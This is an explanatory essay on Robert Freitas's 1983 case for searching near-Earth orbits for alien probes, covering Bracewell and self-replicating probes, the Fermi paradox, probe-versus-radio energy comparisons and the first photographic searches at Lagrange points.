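# Robert Freitas's argument for searching the solar system for extraterrestrial artifacts

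## What did Freitas propose, and what was he answering?

The search for extraterrestrial artifacts (SETA) is the attempt to find physical objects in the solar system that another civilisation made. It is a small branch of the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), which mostly involves listening for radio or optical signals from other stars. Robert Freitas, an American science writer, argued for SETA in 1983 in three consecutive papers in the *Journal of the British Interplanetary Society*. He held that an advanced civilisation exploring the Galaxy would be more likely to send machines than radio messages, and that such a machine could be in the solar system now, since nobody had searched well enough to rule this out. He was arguing against the claim, newly prominent at the time, that the absence of visitors proves humanity is alone.

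Freitas came to the subject from outside astronomy. A short biography printed with his *The Cereal Box Syndrome* (1981) lists a degree in physics and psychology, a law degree with a speciality in space law, and a book in progress on extraterrestrial life. The author's note to his *Fermi's Paradox* (1984) credits him with three searches, two for probes in Earth orbit and one by radio. He reported that the first cost about three hundred dollars.

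Freitas's 1983 papers centre on a proposition he called the Artifact Hypothesis. *The Search for Extraterrestrial Artifacts (SETA)* (Freitas, 1983) words it as the claim that a technologically advanced society beyond the Earth has embarked on "a long-term programme of interstellar exploration via transmission of material artifacts". This wording does not mention the solar system, but Freitas infers that unless the programme has only just begun, some trace of it should be here. That inference assumes the programme is large enough to include the Sun.

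### Radio searches and Bracewell's probe

Modern SETI dates from 1959, when the physicists Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison proposed in *Nature* that astronomers listen for signals near 1,420 megahertz, a frequency at which hydrogen gas radiates. The next year the astronomer Frank Drake listened to two nearby stars. Such a search is most likely to succeed if another civilization runs a beacon, a transmitter meant to announce its makers to other stars.

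Ronald Bracewell, a radio astronomer at Stanford, argued in *Nature* in 1960 that this was impractical. *Thinking about Bracewell Probes* (Centauri Dreams, 2026) quotes his paper at length. He considered a case in which a thousand likely stars lie no farther away than the nearest advanced society. We would not know which star to listen to, and that society would not know which to address, so it would have to run a thousand transmitters for many years, each well above a megawatt. For most of the Earth's history, nobody here could have heard them.

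Bracewell proposed instead to send a probe to each likely star and leave it there. The probe would listen for artificial radio signals and transmit them back, so that people on the planet heard their own broadcasts again after a delay of seconds or minutes. If they repeated the echo, that would confirm that somebody was listening, and after a few tests the probe would begin its message. Bracewell suggested that the message might open with a television picture of a constellation.

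A Bracewell probe, as it is now called, does not reproduce, so a civilisation that wants to station one at each of a thousand stars must build a thousand. Bracewell thought it best suited to a moderately populated Galaxy. Freitas (1980) gives the distances in *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe*: radio makes sense if civilisations lie about 10 light-years apart, probes are most useful at around 100, and communication of any kind is close to hopeless at about 1,000.

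Few people in SETI took the idea up. The physicist Edward Purcell, whom Freitas names in *Debunking the Myths of Interstellar Probes* (1983), had said that talk of travelling around the universe "belongs back where it came from, on the cereal box". Freitas named this attitude after the remark. He blamed it partly on the field's founders, who were radio astronomers and attracted other radio astronomers. He also thought his colleagues confused a crewed voyage, which must keep people alive for decades, with a one-way trip by a machine. They also feared any association with UFOs. Freitas wanted none either, and his 1983 papers set UFO reports aside as irrelevant.

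### Fermi's question and the three papers

According to Universe Today's *Beyond "Fermi's Paradox" XV*, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked "Where is everybody?" over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950. Others later turned his question into an argument called the Fermi paradox. In 1975 the astrophysicist Michael Hart started from what he called "Fact A", that no intelligent beings from space are on Earth now, and rejected every explanation he could find except that no such beings exist. In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler added self-replicating probes to the argument. These craft would use local materials to build copies of themselves and send them on to further stars. He reckoned that one civilisation with such machines could take over the Galaxy within 300 million years, and concluded that no such civilisation exists because our solar system is still intact.

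Freitas agreed with Tipler that explorers would use probes, and that probes able to copy themselves would make exploration cheap. But he denied the observation on which Tipler's argument was based.

In *The Case for Interstellar Probes* (1983), Freitas compares probes with radio signals, finds them roughly equal on physical grounds, and prefers probes for practical reasons. He then answers fourteen objections. In *Extraterrestrial Intelligence in the Solar System* (1983), he argues that Hart and Tipler rely on an absence of extraterrestrials that nobody has established. In *The Search for Extraterrestrial Artifacts*, he asks which kinds of artifact would both exist and be visible to us, settles on working probes that can repair themselves, and identifies the orbits near the Earth where a search should start.

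The papers' arguments depend on one another. An empty solar system would be poor evidence that the Galaxy is empty if radio were the better method, and Freitas would have had nothing to propose if someone had already made a thorough search.

### A probe that copies itself

Tipler's argument depends on a machine that nobody has built, so it matters how one might work. Freitas had sketched one in 1980, which he called REPRO. He began with Daedalus, a design by members of the British Interplanetary Society for an uncrewed craft that would fly past Barnard's star without stopping. REPRO has to stop, so Freitas doubled Daedalus and used the whole of the doubled craft, 107,000 tonnes with its fuel, as a brake. He then added a launch stage about a hundred times heavier to get the brake up to speed. The total is 1.07 × 10¹⁰ kg, or some ten million tonnes, about 94 per cent of it helium-3 and deuterium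 for the fusion engines.

The trip to Barnard's star takes about fifty years. REPRO accelerates for four years to 12 per cent of the speed of light, coasts for 43, and slows down for another four. It then enters orbit around a gas giant's small moon, perhaps 100 kilometres across, and lowers a 443-tonne package of machinery called SEED to the surface. Balloon factories in the planet's atmosphere extract fuel. On the moon, robots mine ore, chemical plants refine it, and other machines make and assemble parts. SEED also carries six copies of the complete building instructions, three of which go into rock vaults on the far side of the moon in case a disaster destroys the factory.

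SEED does not begin by building a starship. With only the machines it brought, that would take 390,000 years. For the first 500 years it makes more of itself, and its mass follows the equation

M(t) = M₀ e^(kt)

where M₀ is the 443 tonnes that landed and k is about 1.3 per cent a year. At that rate the mass doubles roughly every 52 years. After 500 years the package has become a factory of 346,000 tonnes, 781 times its original size, and a plant 781 times larger can do the 390,000-year job in 500. From then on the factory turns out one complete REPRO every 500 years, each with a new SEED aboard. Freitas suggested that a factory might last 5,000 years in all, which is time enough for nine.

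These figures are rough, despite their decimal places. No engineer had designed a ship of that size, so Freitas scaled up the parts of Daedalus. When he did not know what a component was made of, he used the mix of materials that the United States consumed between 1972 and 1976, with some adjustments. He also assumed that several technologies would improve tenfold. He said that REPRO was meant to show that such a ship is plausible, not to serve as a blueprint.

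In 1983 he used a rounder number, ten copies per probe. Generation *g* then has 10^*g* probes, so the eleventh has 10¹¹, or a hundred billion, roughly the number of stars in the Galaxy. The choice of ten hardly matters. With nine copies per probe, the count passes 10¹¹ in the twelfth generation, and with two, in the thirty-seventh. Failures also matter little if their rate stays steady. If half of every ten copies are lost, sixteen generations are enough. A fault that passes from parent to offspring would matter more, because it could end a whole line of probes.

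Freitas estimated that all this would take one to ten million years. A factory needs 5,500 years to build itself and then ten probes, so eleven generations take about 60,000 years. Nearly all the remaining time is travel, because a craft moving at a tenth of the speed of light needs a million years to cross a galaxy 100,000 light-years wide.

Whether probes should copy themselves depends on how far the senders want to explore. In *Comparison of Reproducing and Nonreproducing Starprobe Strategies for Galactic Exploration*, Valdes and Freitas (1980) modelled self-replicating and non-replicating probes and counted the reports that reached home over time. Non-replicating Bracewell probes did better for searches of up to about a thousand stars, or 100 light-years. Past a million stars, or 1,000 light-years, self-replicating probes did better than every other type they modelled, including probes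 that move on from star to star without reproducing. They concluded that a non-replicating probe in the solar system would most likely have come from within about 1,000 light-years, and a replicating one from much farther away.

Freitas expected the two kinds of probe to work together. In his 1983 account, the explorers put their factories in uninhabited systems, to avoid disturbing anyone, and send ordinary probes from there to the few systems with life. He therefore hoped to find a Bracewell probe near the Earth, possibly one built by a machine like REPRO.

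### Who thought of it first, and has anyone built one?

Freitas did not originate the idea of the self-replicating probe and does not claim to have. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) credit the computer scientist Michael Arbib with the first proposal in the scientific literature, in 1974. They claim the first quantitative engineering analysis of a complete probe for the REPRO paper. They write that Tipler, who often gets credit for the idea, inadvertently left out the earlier work and corrected the omission thirteen years later. Freitas's own priority is at stake in this account, but he and Merkle cite the pages where Tipler made the correction. They also dislike the popular name "von Neumann probe". The mathematician John von Neumann founded the theory of self-reproducing machines, but they know of no evidence that he applied it to interstellar travel.

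In 1983 Freitas cited a NASA study that had concluded self-reproducing spacecraft were a feasible goal by the year 2000. He had co-edited the study, so it was not independent support, and its forecast was wrong. In *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, Borgue and Hein (2020) wrote that such craft "remain hypothetical to date". The robots that came closest assembled copies of themselves from ready-made parts. Borgue and Hein proposed a probe of under 100 kilograms and judged it feasible with existing or near-term technology, provided it carried the microchips and other complex electronics for its copies from Earth.

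That condition severely limits interstellar use, because a probe that cannot make chips can have only as many descendants as it has packed chips for, and the eleven-generation calculation requires a hundred billion sets. Electronics had been a problem in 1980 too. Freitas calculated that SEED would need about 700 tonnes of chip-fabricating robots to equip the factory on schedule, far more than the whole package weighed. He proposed instead that half of a much smaller stock spend 267 years multiplying as general-purpose machines and only then convert to electronics. Borgue and Hein also worried that AI could not run a large mining and manufacturing operation by itself, but they were judging the AI of 2020, which is now well out of date.

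Tipler's argument depends on self-replicating probes, but Freitas's can do without them, since a civilisation could carry out a long programme of exploration with Bracewell probes alone. He would then have less reason to expect a probe in our solar system, because the senders would probably have to live within about a thousand light-years. In either case, Freitas was thinking of societies far more advanced than ours, and the failure of human engineers to build a REPRO in forty years is weak evidence about what such societies can do.

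Freitas wanted a hypothesis that observers could test, and he accepted that the test might go against him. He excluded perfectly hidden probes from the outset, because no search could find them. He conceded to Hart and Tipler that if observation disproves the Artifact Hypothesis, and if the arguments for probes over radio are conclusive, the case that no other civilisation exists "becomes far more compelling".

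## Why would a civilisation send probes rather than radio signals?

Freitas's argument depends on explorers preferring probes to radio signals, and he first looked for a reason in physics. *The Case for Interstellar Probes* assumes that every surviving society is economical. It scores each method by multiplying the number of bits delivered by their speed, then dividing by the energy the sender uses.

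### The figure of merit

A radio channel of bandwidth B can carry at most B log₂(1 + S/N) bits a second, where S/N is the strength of the signal divided by that of the noise. Freitas took the widest bandwidth possible, equal to the carrier frequency ν, so a transmission lasting t seconds carries νt log₂(1 + S/N) bits. He allowed one photon per cycle. Each photon has energy hν, where h is Planck's constant, which makes the total energy hν²t. The bits travel at the speed of light, c, so

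K(signal) = (c/hν) log₂(1 + S/N)

A probe of mass M contains energy Mc². Suppose that it stores data in energy levels, and that reading one takes a time Δt. Quantum uncertainty then blurs together any levels closer than h/Δt, so the probe can hold at most Mc²Δt/h bits. It travels at speed V. Freitas put its energy cost, including braking, at 2Mc²/√(1 − V²/c²). The mass cancels, leaving

K(probe) = (Δt/2h) V √(1 − V²/c²)

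He then set νΔt to about 1 and divided one score by the other:

K(signal)/K(probe) = (2c/V) log₂(1 + S/N) / √(1 − V²/c²)

Probes perform best at 71 per cent of the speed of light. Even at that speed, signals outperform them by a factor of 4 when the signal-to-noise ratio is 1, and by a factor of 40 when it is 1,000. Probes do better only if the ratio falls below about 0.2. In most of the paper, Freitas assumes that probes travel at a tenth of the speed of light, where the factors are about 20 and 200. He thought such gaps small. He had calculated from the designs in Project Cyclops, a NASA study of radio SETI, that microwaves outperform visible light by a factor of 9,000, yet astronomers still took optical searches seriously.

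The formula describes a probe that nobody knows how to build. At the hydrogen frequency of 1,420 megahertz, it gives a storage limit of about 10³⁸ bits per gram. Hippke, Leyland and Learned (2017), in *Benchmarking inscribed matter probes*, put DNA at 5 × 10²⁰ bits per gram and estimated that a sturdy tape made of carbon and fluorine atoms could store about 10²³. Freitas's probe would therefore hold about a million billion times more per gram than the tape.

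Other simplifications favour radio. Freitas counted every photon as delivered, although a beam spreads as it travels and nearly all of it misses the receiver. He also counted the probe's whole rest energy as energy needed to send it, as if the senders had to create its matter. Counting only the energy of motion would raise the score of a probe at a tenth of light speed about two hundredfold. The errors in both directions are too large for the formula to show which method is better. Freitas concluded only that physics gives no strong reason to choose either method, and went on to practical reasons.

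### What the senders get for their trouble

The most important advantage of a probe is that it reports back whether or not anyone lives in the system it visits. It can find forests, animals, or intelligent beings who have never built a radio. A beacon can only reach people who are listening for it, so its makers could run it for a million years, hear nothing, and learn very little about how common life is. A million working probes would have described a million planetary systems.

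Freitas also argued that probes need no further resources from their senders after launch, since they can draw energy and materials from the systems they reach. A beacon needs power and maintenance for as long as it runs.

His other reasons apply if the target system is inhabited. Two societies 500 light-years apart would need a thousand years to exchange one question and answer by radio. A probe in orbit could learn the local language and then reply within seconds. The locals might dismiss a faint signal as a hoax or an odd natural phenomenon, but they could examine a nearby machine. If the probe's makers had died out in the meantime, it would still hold a record of them.

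Safety is another reason to send probes, since anyone who detects a beacon knows where its makers live. A probe can keep its origin secret, send encrypted reports through relays in uninhabited systems, and give a false impression of its makers' strength. *Broadband Searches for Extraterrestrial Technological Intelligence* (2026) agrees that a civilisation afraid of its neighbours would not broadcast. But such a civilisation might well not send probes either, because anyone who found one would learn that its makers exist.

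These advantages matter mostly to a civilisation that wants to explore, so Freitas's argument is weaker for one that wants only to announce itself.

### Does the energy come out even?

Freitas claimed that probes and beacons take about the same energy to send. He compared a one-gigawatt beacon running for a million years with a million 100-kilogram probes, launched one a year and travelling at a tenth of the speed of light. The beacon uses about 3 × 10²² joules, and the probes carry a total of about 4.5 × 10²² joules of kinetic energy. These figures are similar, but they leave out the energy a rocket needs to push its own fuel and to brake at the other end. With the fusion rocket that Freitas describes in the same paper, each probe would need 400 kilograms of propellant. The exhaust of the whole fleet would then carry about 2.8 × 10²³ joules, about nine times what the beacon uses.

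Freitas also said that self-replicating probes would reduce the energy needed to 10²⁰ joules, because the senders have to launch only one. That figure is the kinetic energy of a 100-tonne payload, doubled to allow for braking, and it leaves out the fuel. Freitas's design for such a probe, REPRO, had a payload of 1,000 tonnes and carried about 10¹⁰ kilograms of deuterium and helium-3. The following estimate is not Freitas's. Fusing a kilogram of that mixture releases about 3.5 × 10¹⁴ joules, so REPRO's fuel would yield roughly 3.5 × 10²⁴ joules if all of it burned. This is 35,000 times his 10²⁰-joule figure and about a hundred times the energy the beacon uses in a million years.

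Freitas (1980) argued in *Interstellar Probes* that neither beacons nor starprobes are realistic for a society like ours. He expected them to come from a civilisation of the kind the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev called Type II, which commands the whole output of its star, about 10²⁶ watts. Such a civilisation generates the energy in the fuel of REPRO, Freitas's self-replicating probe, in less than a twentieth of a second. Humanity, at about 10¹³ watts, would need some 11,000 years. Energy would therefore not stop a Type II civilisation from sending probes, but self-replicating ones are an efficient choice only for senders who want to reach a very large number of stars.

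### Would a probe last?

Freitas used the Daedalus study's reliability figure of 99.99 per cent over 50 years. A span of 100,000 years contains 2,000 such periods, so he gave a probe an 82 per cent chance (0.9999^2000) of still working at the end.

The arithmetic is right, but the period is short for Freitas's purposes, since he also wrote of probes waiting in orbit for millions of years. At the same failure rate, a probe's chance of surviving is about 14 per cent after one million years and about one in 500 million after ten million. The Daedalus figure is already based on a ship that repairs its broken parts and returns them to service.

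Freitas also mentioned integrated circuits with a mean life of 100 million hours, or about 11,000 years. If they fail at a constant rate, each has about a 1 in 6,000 chance of lasting 100,000 years. A probe that has been here for geological ages must therefore be able to make new parts, including electronics. Centauri Dreams' *Immortal Interstellar Probes* describes prototypes from NASA and a Korean institute of electronics that have healed radiation damage between 1,000 and 10,000 times. These results are encouraging, but repairing a chip is much easier than making one from asteroid material.

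### Purcell, Drake and Oliver

Purcell (1960), in *Radioastronomy and Communication Through Space*, made the best-known case against starflight. He considered a round trip at 99 per cent of the speed of light and found that even a perfect engine would need 200,000 tons of matter and as much antimatter. Freitas answered that nobody has to travel so fast. For a rocket that speeds up to v and then stops, with exhaust speed u, the starting mass divided by the final mass is

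[(c + v)/(c − v)]^(c/u)

With fusion exhaust at an eighth of the speed of light, the mass ratio is 5 for a spacecraft travelling at a tenth of light speed and about 2 × 10¹⁸ for one at 99 per cent. Freitas noted that the Space Shuttle's ratio was about 22.

Freitas was right that the speed Purcell assumed made the problem look hopeless, but a mass ratio of 5 understates the difficulty, because the final mass includes empty tanks and engines as well as the payload. REPRO, designed to cruise at 12 per cent of light speed, would have weighed more than 10,000 times its payload at launch.

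Freitas also misquoted Purcell's cereal-box remark as mocking travel "in spaceships". The original phrase, as given by Phoenix (2015) in *The Cereal Box*, was "in space suits", and Purcell was talking about human travellers.

Frank Drake objected to the expense of probes. By Freitas's account, he calculated that a launch would take thousands of times the power consumption of the United States, or a hundred times its gross national product, and thought a society would rather spend the money on living well at home. *On the Question of Interstellar Travel* similarly argues that advanced civilisations avoid travel because it is expensive and perhaps dangerous, and because sending information is so easy. Freitas replied, fairly, that a Type II civilisation can't be judged by human budgets, and that a beacon uses energy too. He added that the energy for a probe would not be enough to remake the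 senders' home planets, since estimates for making Mars and Venus habitable ran from 10²⁴ to 10²⁸ joules and his probe needed only 10²⁰. This last reply fails if REPRO's fuel is counted, because the total is then 3.5 × 10²⁴ joules, which is within that range.

Some critics said that a civilisation would develop radio first because it is simpler. Freitas replied that people built rockets centuries before radio, which is true but is weak evidence about starships. Others said that a probe would be obsolete by the time it arrived. Freitas answered that this hardly matters if the probe still does its job, and matters even less to the people who find it.

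Bernard Oliver, who co-edited the Cyclops study, objected that it would be hard to get the probes' data home. He imagined a thousand probes spread over 80 light-years, each with a 10-kilowatt transmitter and a 10-metre dish. Each could send back one bit a second if the senders kept more than a thousand 100-metre dishes trained on the probes. He thought anyone with that many dishes might as well search by radio. Freitas replied that the probes would usually have nothing new to report, and that Bracewell had told him a single dish could check them in turn. He added that no one would hear anything if every civilisation only listened.

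The last point is a good one, but a shared dish would collect data very slowly. At Oliver's rate, it would receive about 32,000 bits (four kilobytes) a year from each probe, which is too little for the full report on every star system that Freitas had promised.

### Getting the data home

Lasers do better than Oliver's radio link, though still not very well. Gertz and Marcy (2022), in *Engineering an Interstellar Communications Network by Deploying Relay Probes*, considered a probe near the Sun with a one-metre laser transmitter aimed at Alpha Centauri, 4.3 light-years away. By the time the beam arrives it is 15 million kilometres wide, and a one-metre telescope catches one photon in 2 × 10²⁰. If the probe spends all the energy in 100 kilograms of uranium-235, about 2 × 10¹³ photons reach the telescope. At one bit per photon, that comes to about 2.5 terabytes in total. (Gertz and Marcy write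 20 terabytes, apparently having taken bits for bytes.)

Gertz and Marcy showed that the data rate rises with the fourth power of the size of the optics, if both ends use the same size, and falls with the square of the distance. A civilisation could therefore raise the rate by building much bigger probes or by placing relays between the stars. Cutting the distance between relays from one light-year to a hundredth of a light-year raises the rate 10,000 times, and about 420 relays would reach Alpha Centauri at that spacing. Gertz and Marcy also suggest that a probe in the solar system might ask humans to transmit on its behalf, since our telescopes are larger than the probe's.

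Most of Freitas's reasons for preferring probes, including secrecy and quick conversation, also apply to proposals for probes linked by relays. But relays need fuel, station-keeping and replacement, so the sender would have to keep supplying resources after launch, which Freitas's probes don't require. A chain of relays would also reveal the sender's direction to anyone who found it.

### One probe for each star, or one that multiplies?

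A civilisation that chooses probes must still decide whether to make them self-replicating. Valdes and Freitas found the crossover at about 1,000 stars, using a model in which every probe travels at 10 per cent of light speed and one star in ten is worth visiting. The senders can build an ordinary probe every ten years. A self-replicating probe takes them a century to build, and it then copies itself on REPRO's timetable. Ordinary probes get a long head start, but their number grows at a constant rate while the number of self-replicating probes grows exponentially. Changing the speed to 1 or 50 per cent of light speed hardly affected the result.

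That crossover concerns how fast the reports come in, but Valdes and Freitas also compared costs. If a self-replicating probe costs as much as a hundred ordinary ones, it becomes cheaper once it and its descendants have explored more than a hundred stars. Valdes and Freitas guessed that it would cost between 100 and 1,000 times as much as an ordinary probe.

This figure is reasonable if the ordinary probe is about as big as Daedalus, which had roughly 1/200 the mass of REPRO, but it is much too low for the 100-kilogram probes in Freitas's 1983 example. If cost is proportional to energy, one fully fuelled REPRO costs as much as roughly twelve million of those small probes, and the crossover moves from hundreds of stars to millions. Senders who can make do with small probes would have little reason to build self-reproducing ones unless they meant to explore a large part of the Galaxy.

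### Writing the message on matter

Rose and Wright reopened the argument about energy in *Inscribed matter as an energy-efficient means of communication with an extraterrestrial civilization* (2004), observing that earlier work had favoured radio because of a "perceived need for haste". If delay is acceptable, the sender can write the message on a piece of matter and launch it. They compared this with radio between two dishes like the one at Arecibo in Puerto Rico, 10,000 light-years apart. Rose's own summary in *Cosmic Communications* puts matter's energy advantage at a factor of about 5 × 10¹⁵, which falls to 10⁸ after allowing for shielding and other additional requirements.

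Freitas had found the two methods nearly equal, but his formula omits distance, which accounts for much of the difference. A radio beam keeps spreading as it travels, while a launched object arrives whole at any distance.

However, sending a physical object takes less energy than radio only for long messages. According to Rose, the break-even point at 10,000 light-years is about 10¹⁴ bits, roughly the written contents of the Library of Congress. Radio takes less energy for shorter messages because of the weight of the shielding a physical object needs. A beacon's usual message, "we exist", is very short, so this result does not count against beacons used for that purpose.

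Hippke and colleagues reached a similar conclusion assuming realistic storage. Carbon tape carried at a tenth of the speed of light would deliver about 10¹¹ bits per joule. An X-ray laser link would need apertures a kilometre wide at both ends to match that over the distance to Alpha Centauri, and 27 kilometres wide over 3,300 light-years. The team expected the tape to survive journeys of up to about a million years.

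They also found that light can be more efficient than probes if telescopes use a star's gravity as a lens. The star bends passing light to a focus, where a one-metre telescope collects as much light as an ordinary one 75 kilometres wide. This makes light more efficient than probes travelling at a tenth of light speed, out to a few thousand light-years. Inscribed matter would then be useful mainly for leaving an object in a planetary system for somebody to find later. Gertz and Marcy doubt that the telescopes would work in practice, because the focus is only a few metres across and the planets shift the Sun by a million kilometres.

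This makes it more plausible that a civilisation would send an artifact, but not necessarily the kind Freitas wanted to look for. An inscribed pebble cannot repair itself, hold a conversation or report home. Rose suggests sifting through dust, pebbles and rocks, which is very different from looking for a working spacecraft. Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026), in *The Search for Technosignatures*, combine the two ideas in a probe that carries a large archive and has antennas to communicate with local inhabitants and with its makers. Freitas described a similar probe in 1983.

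### Beacons on a budget

Some researchers still defend beacons. Apai, Lin and Wagner (2026), in *The Interstellar Laser Beacons Hypothesis and the Cosmic Lighthouses Project*, imagine a sender with limited resources that wants to influence whoever receives its message. They think it would mass-produce cheap, sturdy lasers and let them drift out of its home system, as the Voyager spacecraft are doing from ours, until the star's glare no longer hid their flashes. In their example, a laser fires 413 pulses a second, each carrying 1,000 joules and lasting ten microseconds. A one-metre telescope could detect it from about 65 light-years away after watching for a week. Existing sky surveys would almost certainly miss it because they use exposures of seconds or longer.

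The beam's average power is only about 400 kilowatts, far less than Freitas's gigawatt, but it is so narrow that it reaches only one planetary system at a time. About 3,000 stars lie within 65 light-years, and signalling all of them at once would take 1.2 gigawatts. The sender could use less power by targeting them in turn, at the risk of flashing at a planet while nobody there is looking. Either way, the sender would learn nothing about those planets unless somebody replied.

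Radio astronomers depend heavily on beacons, but *Results of ten years of UCLA SETI searches* (2026) acknowledges that we can neither assume nor reject their existence.

Corbet (2025), in *A Less Terrifying Universe?*, doubts that anyone would keep a powerful beacon running for long enough. If it must run for about as long as a probe takes to cross the Galaxy, he suggests, a civilisation might as well send the probe, which can bring back other kinds of information. But he expects civilisations to stop sending probes as well. He thinks they all reach the same technological limit, and after meeting a few others at that level they learn less from each new encounter. They may also come to fear what a vast population of intelligent, self-replicating machines could become.

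This directly challenges the long programme of exploration that the Artifact Hypothesis assumes. Corbet admits that the argument's weakest point may be that it requires every civilisation in the Galaxy either to lose interest in such probes or never to want them. A single civilisation that carried on could put a probe in our solar system.

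## Where would a probe be, and have we looked?

Nobody can search the whole solar system for a machine a few metres across, so Freitas first worked out which artifacts a search could find. In *If They Are Here, Where Are They?* (Freitas, 1983), he sorts them by what their makers intended. He argues that an advanced civilisation would know how to get our attention, so we would already have noticed any object it wanted us to notice. It would also know how to hide an object so that we will not find it. A search can therefore succeed only if the makers don't care whether we find the object.

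Freitas then considered four kinds of unhidden artifact and ruled out all but one. He easily dismissed astroengineering, the rebuilding of planets or stars, because an exploitative civilisation in our neighbourhood would have taken the planets apart and drained the Sun of fuel, and we would not be here. Other writers had suggested that alien industry might have produced Pluto's odd orbit or the asteroid belt, but both have ordinary explanations.

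Self-replicating machines could be here, but we would be very lucky to see one at work. A factory would be at most a kilometre across and would finish its copies in 100 to 1,000 years, and even 1,000 years is less than a four-millionth of the Earth's age. Above all, Freitas expected the senders to keep their factories out of inhabited systems, because the rarer intelligent species are, the more an undisturbed one is worth to them. Colonists with replicating machines would have left clearer marks, since they could turn the whole asteroid belt into spacecraft in under 10,000 years, but the large asteroids Ceres and Pallas are still there.

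He also dismissed passive objects such as monuments and buried archives. Makers who wanted such an object found would have put it somewhere obvious, and an archive that cannot repair itself would probably not last. Engineers who had come this far would want to keep watching an inhabited planet, which a monument cannot do. That left active probes that can repair themselves.

Freitas was too quick to dismiss dead machines, arguing that a self-repairing probe does not become a derelict and that a mature technology has few accidents. A programme that ran for hundreds of millions of years might well leave more wrecks than working probes. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu (2011), in *On the likelihood of non-terrestrial artifacts in the Solar System*, include defunct technology among the possible artifacts. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) suggests that factories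 could have left unusual isotopes from nuclear power, which people may find when they start mining the Moon and asteroids.

### Why has it not called?

Freitas preferred probes partly because a probe in orbit could converse with a planet's inhabitants without long delays. People have used radio for more than a century and no probe has answered, so any probe near the Earth must be silent.

Freitas offered several explanations for why a probe might not have contacted us. A probe sent to survey the solar system could do its work without contacting us. Its makers may want to talk only to species that pass a test, such as finding the probe or settling a second planet. Or life may be common, in which case the makers have met many species like ours and see no need to hide from us or introduce themselves. Freitas thought this last explanation the most likely. Other writers had proposed that we live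 in a kind of wildlife reserve, or that the visitors are still arguing about what to do with us.

Any of these could be true, but they weaken Freitas's case for probes. A silent probe doesn't converse with anyone or prove that its makers exist. It can still keep its makers' location secret, but a civilisation worried about secrecy would probably hide the probe too, and he excluded hidden probes. The only major advantage left is that a probe reports home. His argument therefore requires senders who are curious enough to watch the Earth for a very long time but don't care whether we notice.

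He was also inconsistent about probes that might test us. In one 1983 paper he gave an "entrance examination" as a reason for silence, while in another he put probes that wait for us to pass a test among those we cannot find. In 1985 Freitas and Valdes allowed that we might find a few of these probes. The test would have to be just within our present abilities, because we would already have passed an easier one and would have no chance of passing a harder one.

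A thorough search near the Earth could rule out unhidden probes of a given size there, but it could not refute the Artifact Hypothesis as Freitas worded it. His wording does not mention the solar system, and a supporter could always say that the probe is hidden. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu distinguish a testable version, in which nobody is trying to hide, from an untestable one, which they compare to faith.

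Researchers have tested once for a probe that sends signals. Radio operators in the 1920s reported echoes with unexplained delays, like those Bracewell expected from a probe. In the 1970s, the British researchers Lawton and Newton ran experiments on such echoes and concluded that they had a natural physical cause.

### How big would it be?

Freitas defined the target of a search, which he called the "limiting artifact", as an object about 1 to 10 metres across that reflects about a tenth of the light falling on it. He based this size on what a probe needs to do.

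It has to see signs of intelligence on the ground, which he took to require a resolution of about 10 metres. A telescope that resolves details of size y from a distance r, in light of wavelength λ, needs an aperture of about

1.22 λr/y

In visible light this comes to roughly 4 metres at 70,000 kilometres and 23 metres at the Moon's distance. Freitas rounded the range to 3–30 metres.

The probe also has to survive meteoroids. Freitas combined a formula for how often they strike with one for how large an impact shatters a block of rock, and got

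L ≈ 10⁻²⁸ V⁴τ²

where L is the smallest size in metres that survives for τ years, and V is the impact speed in metres per second. At 22 kilometres per second, L is about 0.2 metres for 100,000 years and about 20 metres for a million.

Finally, the probe needs an antenna to report home. Freitas allowed anything from one centimetre, which barely concentrates the signal, to 30 metres, which would match the gain of the Arecibo radio telescope.

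These requirements are loose, so 1 to 10 metres is a reasonable choice, but they don't imply that range. Under the meteoroid formula, the required size rises with the square of the time and exceeds two kilometres after ten million years. Freitas wrote elsewhere that a probe of 1 to 10 metres could survive for millions of years, but by his formula it would need shielding or some way to dodge meteoroids. Self-repair would not help a probe that an impact had smashed to pieces. Probes might also be much smaller than he assumed. Vidal and colleagues point out that lighter probes need less fuel, and that engineers have already built computers in millimetre-sized cubes.

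### Where would it park?

Freitas assumed that a probe would stay where it could watch the Earth, collect sunlight and remain in a stable orbit for over a million years without using fuel. This excludes the outer planets. He also ruled out the radiation belts around the Earth, as well as planetary surfaces, where a probe would have a limited view and need a rocket to leave. The table lists the five remaining regions and the brightness of a limiting artifact in each, in magnitudes. Larger magnitudes mean fainter objects, and a difference of five magnitudes is a factor of 100 in brightness.

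| Region | Extent | Magnitude of limiting artifact | Best search by 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth orbit | 70,000–326,400 km from the Earth's centre | 15–18 | Three narrow zones; over 90% unsearched |
| Lunar orbit | 3,000–58,100 km above the Moon | 18–19 | About half, to magnitude 10–18 |
| Orbits around Earth–Moon L4 and L5 | Ellipses up to 300,000 km long | 18–19 | A strip 5° wide, to 17–19 |
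| Orbits near Earth–Moon L1 and L2 | Up to 80,000 km above and below the Moon | About 18–19 | Whole region, to 10–18 |
| Sun–Earth L4 and L5 | As far from the Earth as the Sun is | Too faint for telescopes on the ground | A small part, to 19 |

The Sun's gravity makes the Earth–Moon L4 and L5 points themselves unstable, but theorists had found large stable orbits around them. An object in one of these orbits stays synchronized with the Sun and Moon, so an astronomer can calculate where to point a telescope. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu object that the pressure of sunlight would push a 1-to-10-metre probe away from a Lagrange point unless it had an engine. Freitas relied on simulations in which sunlight had little effect on objects larger than about 20 centimetres. A self-repairing probe would presumably have an engine anyway.

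### The two photographic searches

Freitas and Valdes made the first search in August and September 1979 with a 30-inch telescope at Leuschner Observatory in California, and described it in *A Search for Natural or Artificial Objects* (1980). They took 90 photographs, nine of them for calibration. The rest covered an area about two degrees square around each of six positions: L4, L5 and four predicted places in the stable orbits. These areas total about 24 square degrees, less than 3 per cent of the area that Freitas later said needed searching around L4 and L5.

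They exposed each film twice, for ten minutes each time, moving the telescope slightly in between so that a real object would leave two images and a flaw in the film only one. They found nothing down to about 14th magnitude and concluded, from what they called a preliminary search, that nothing as large as the Skylab space station was at any of the six positions.

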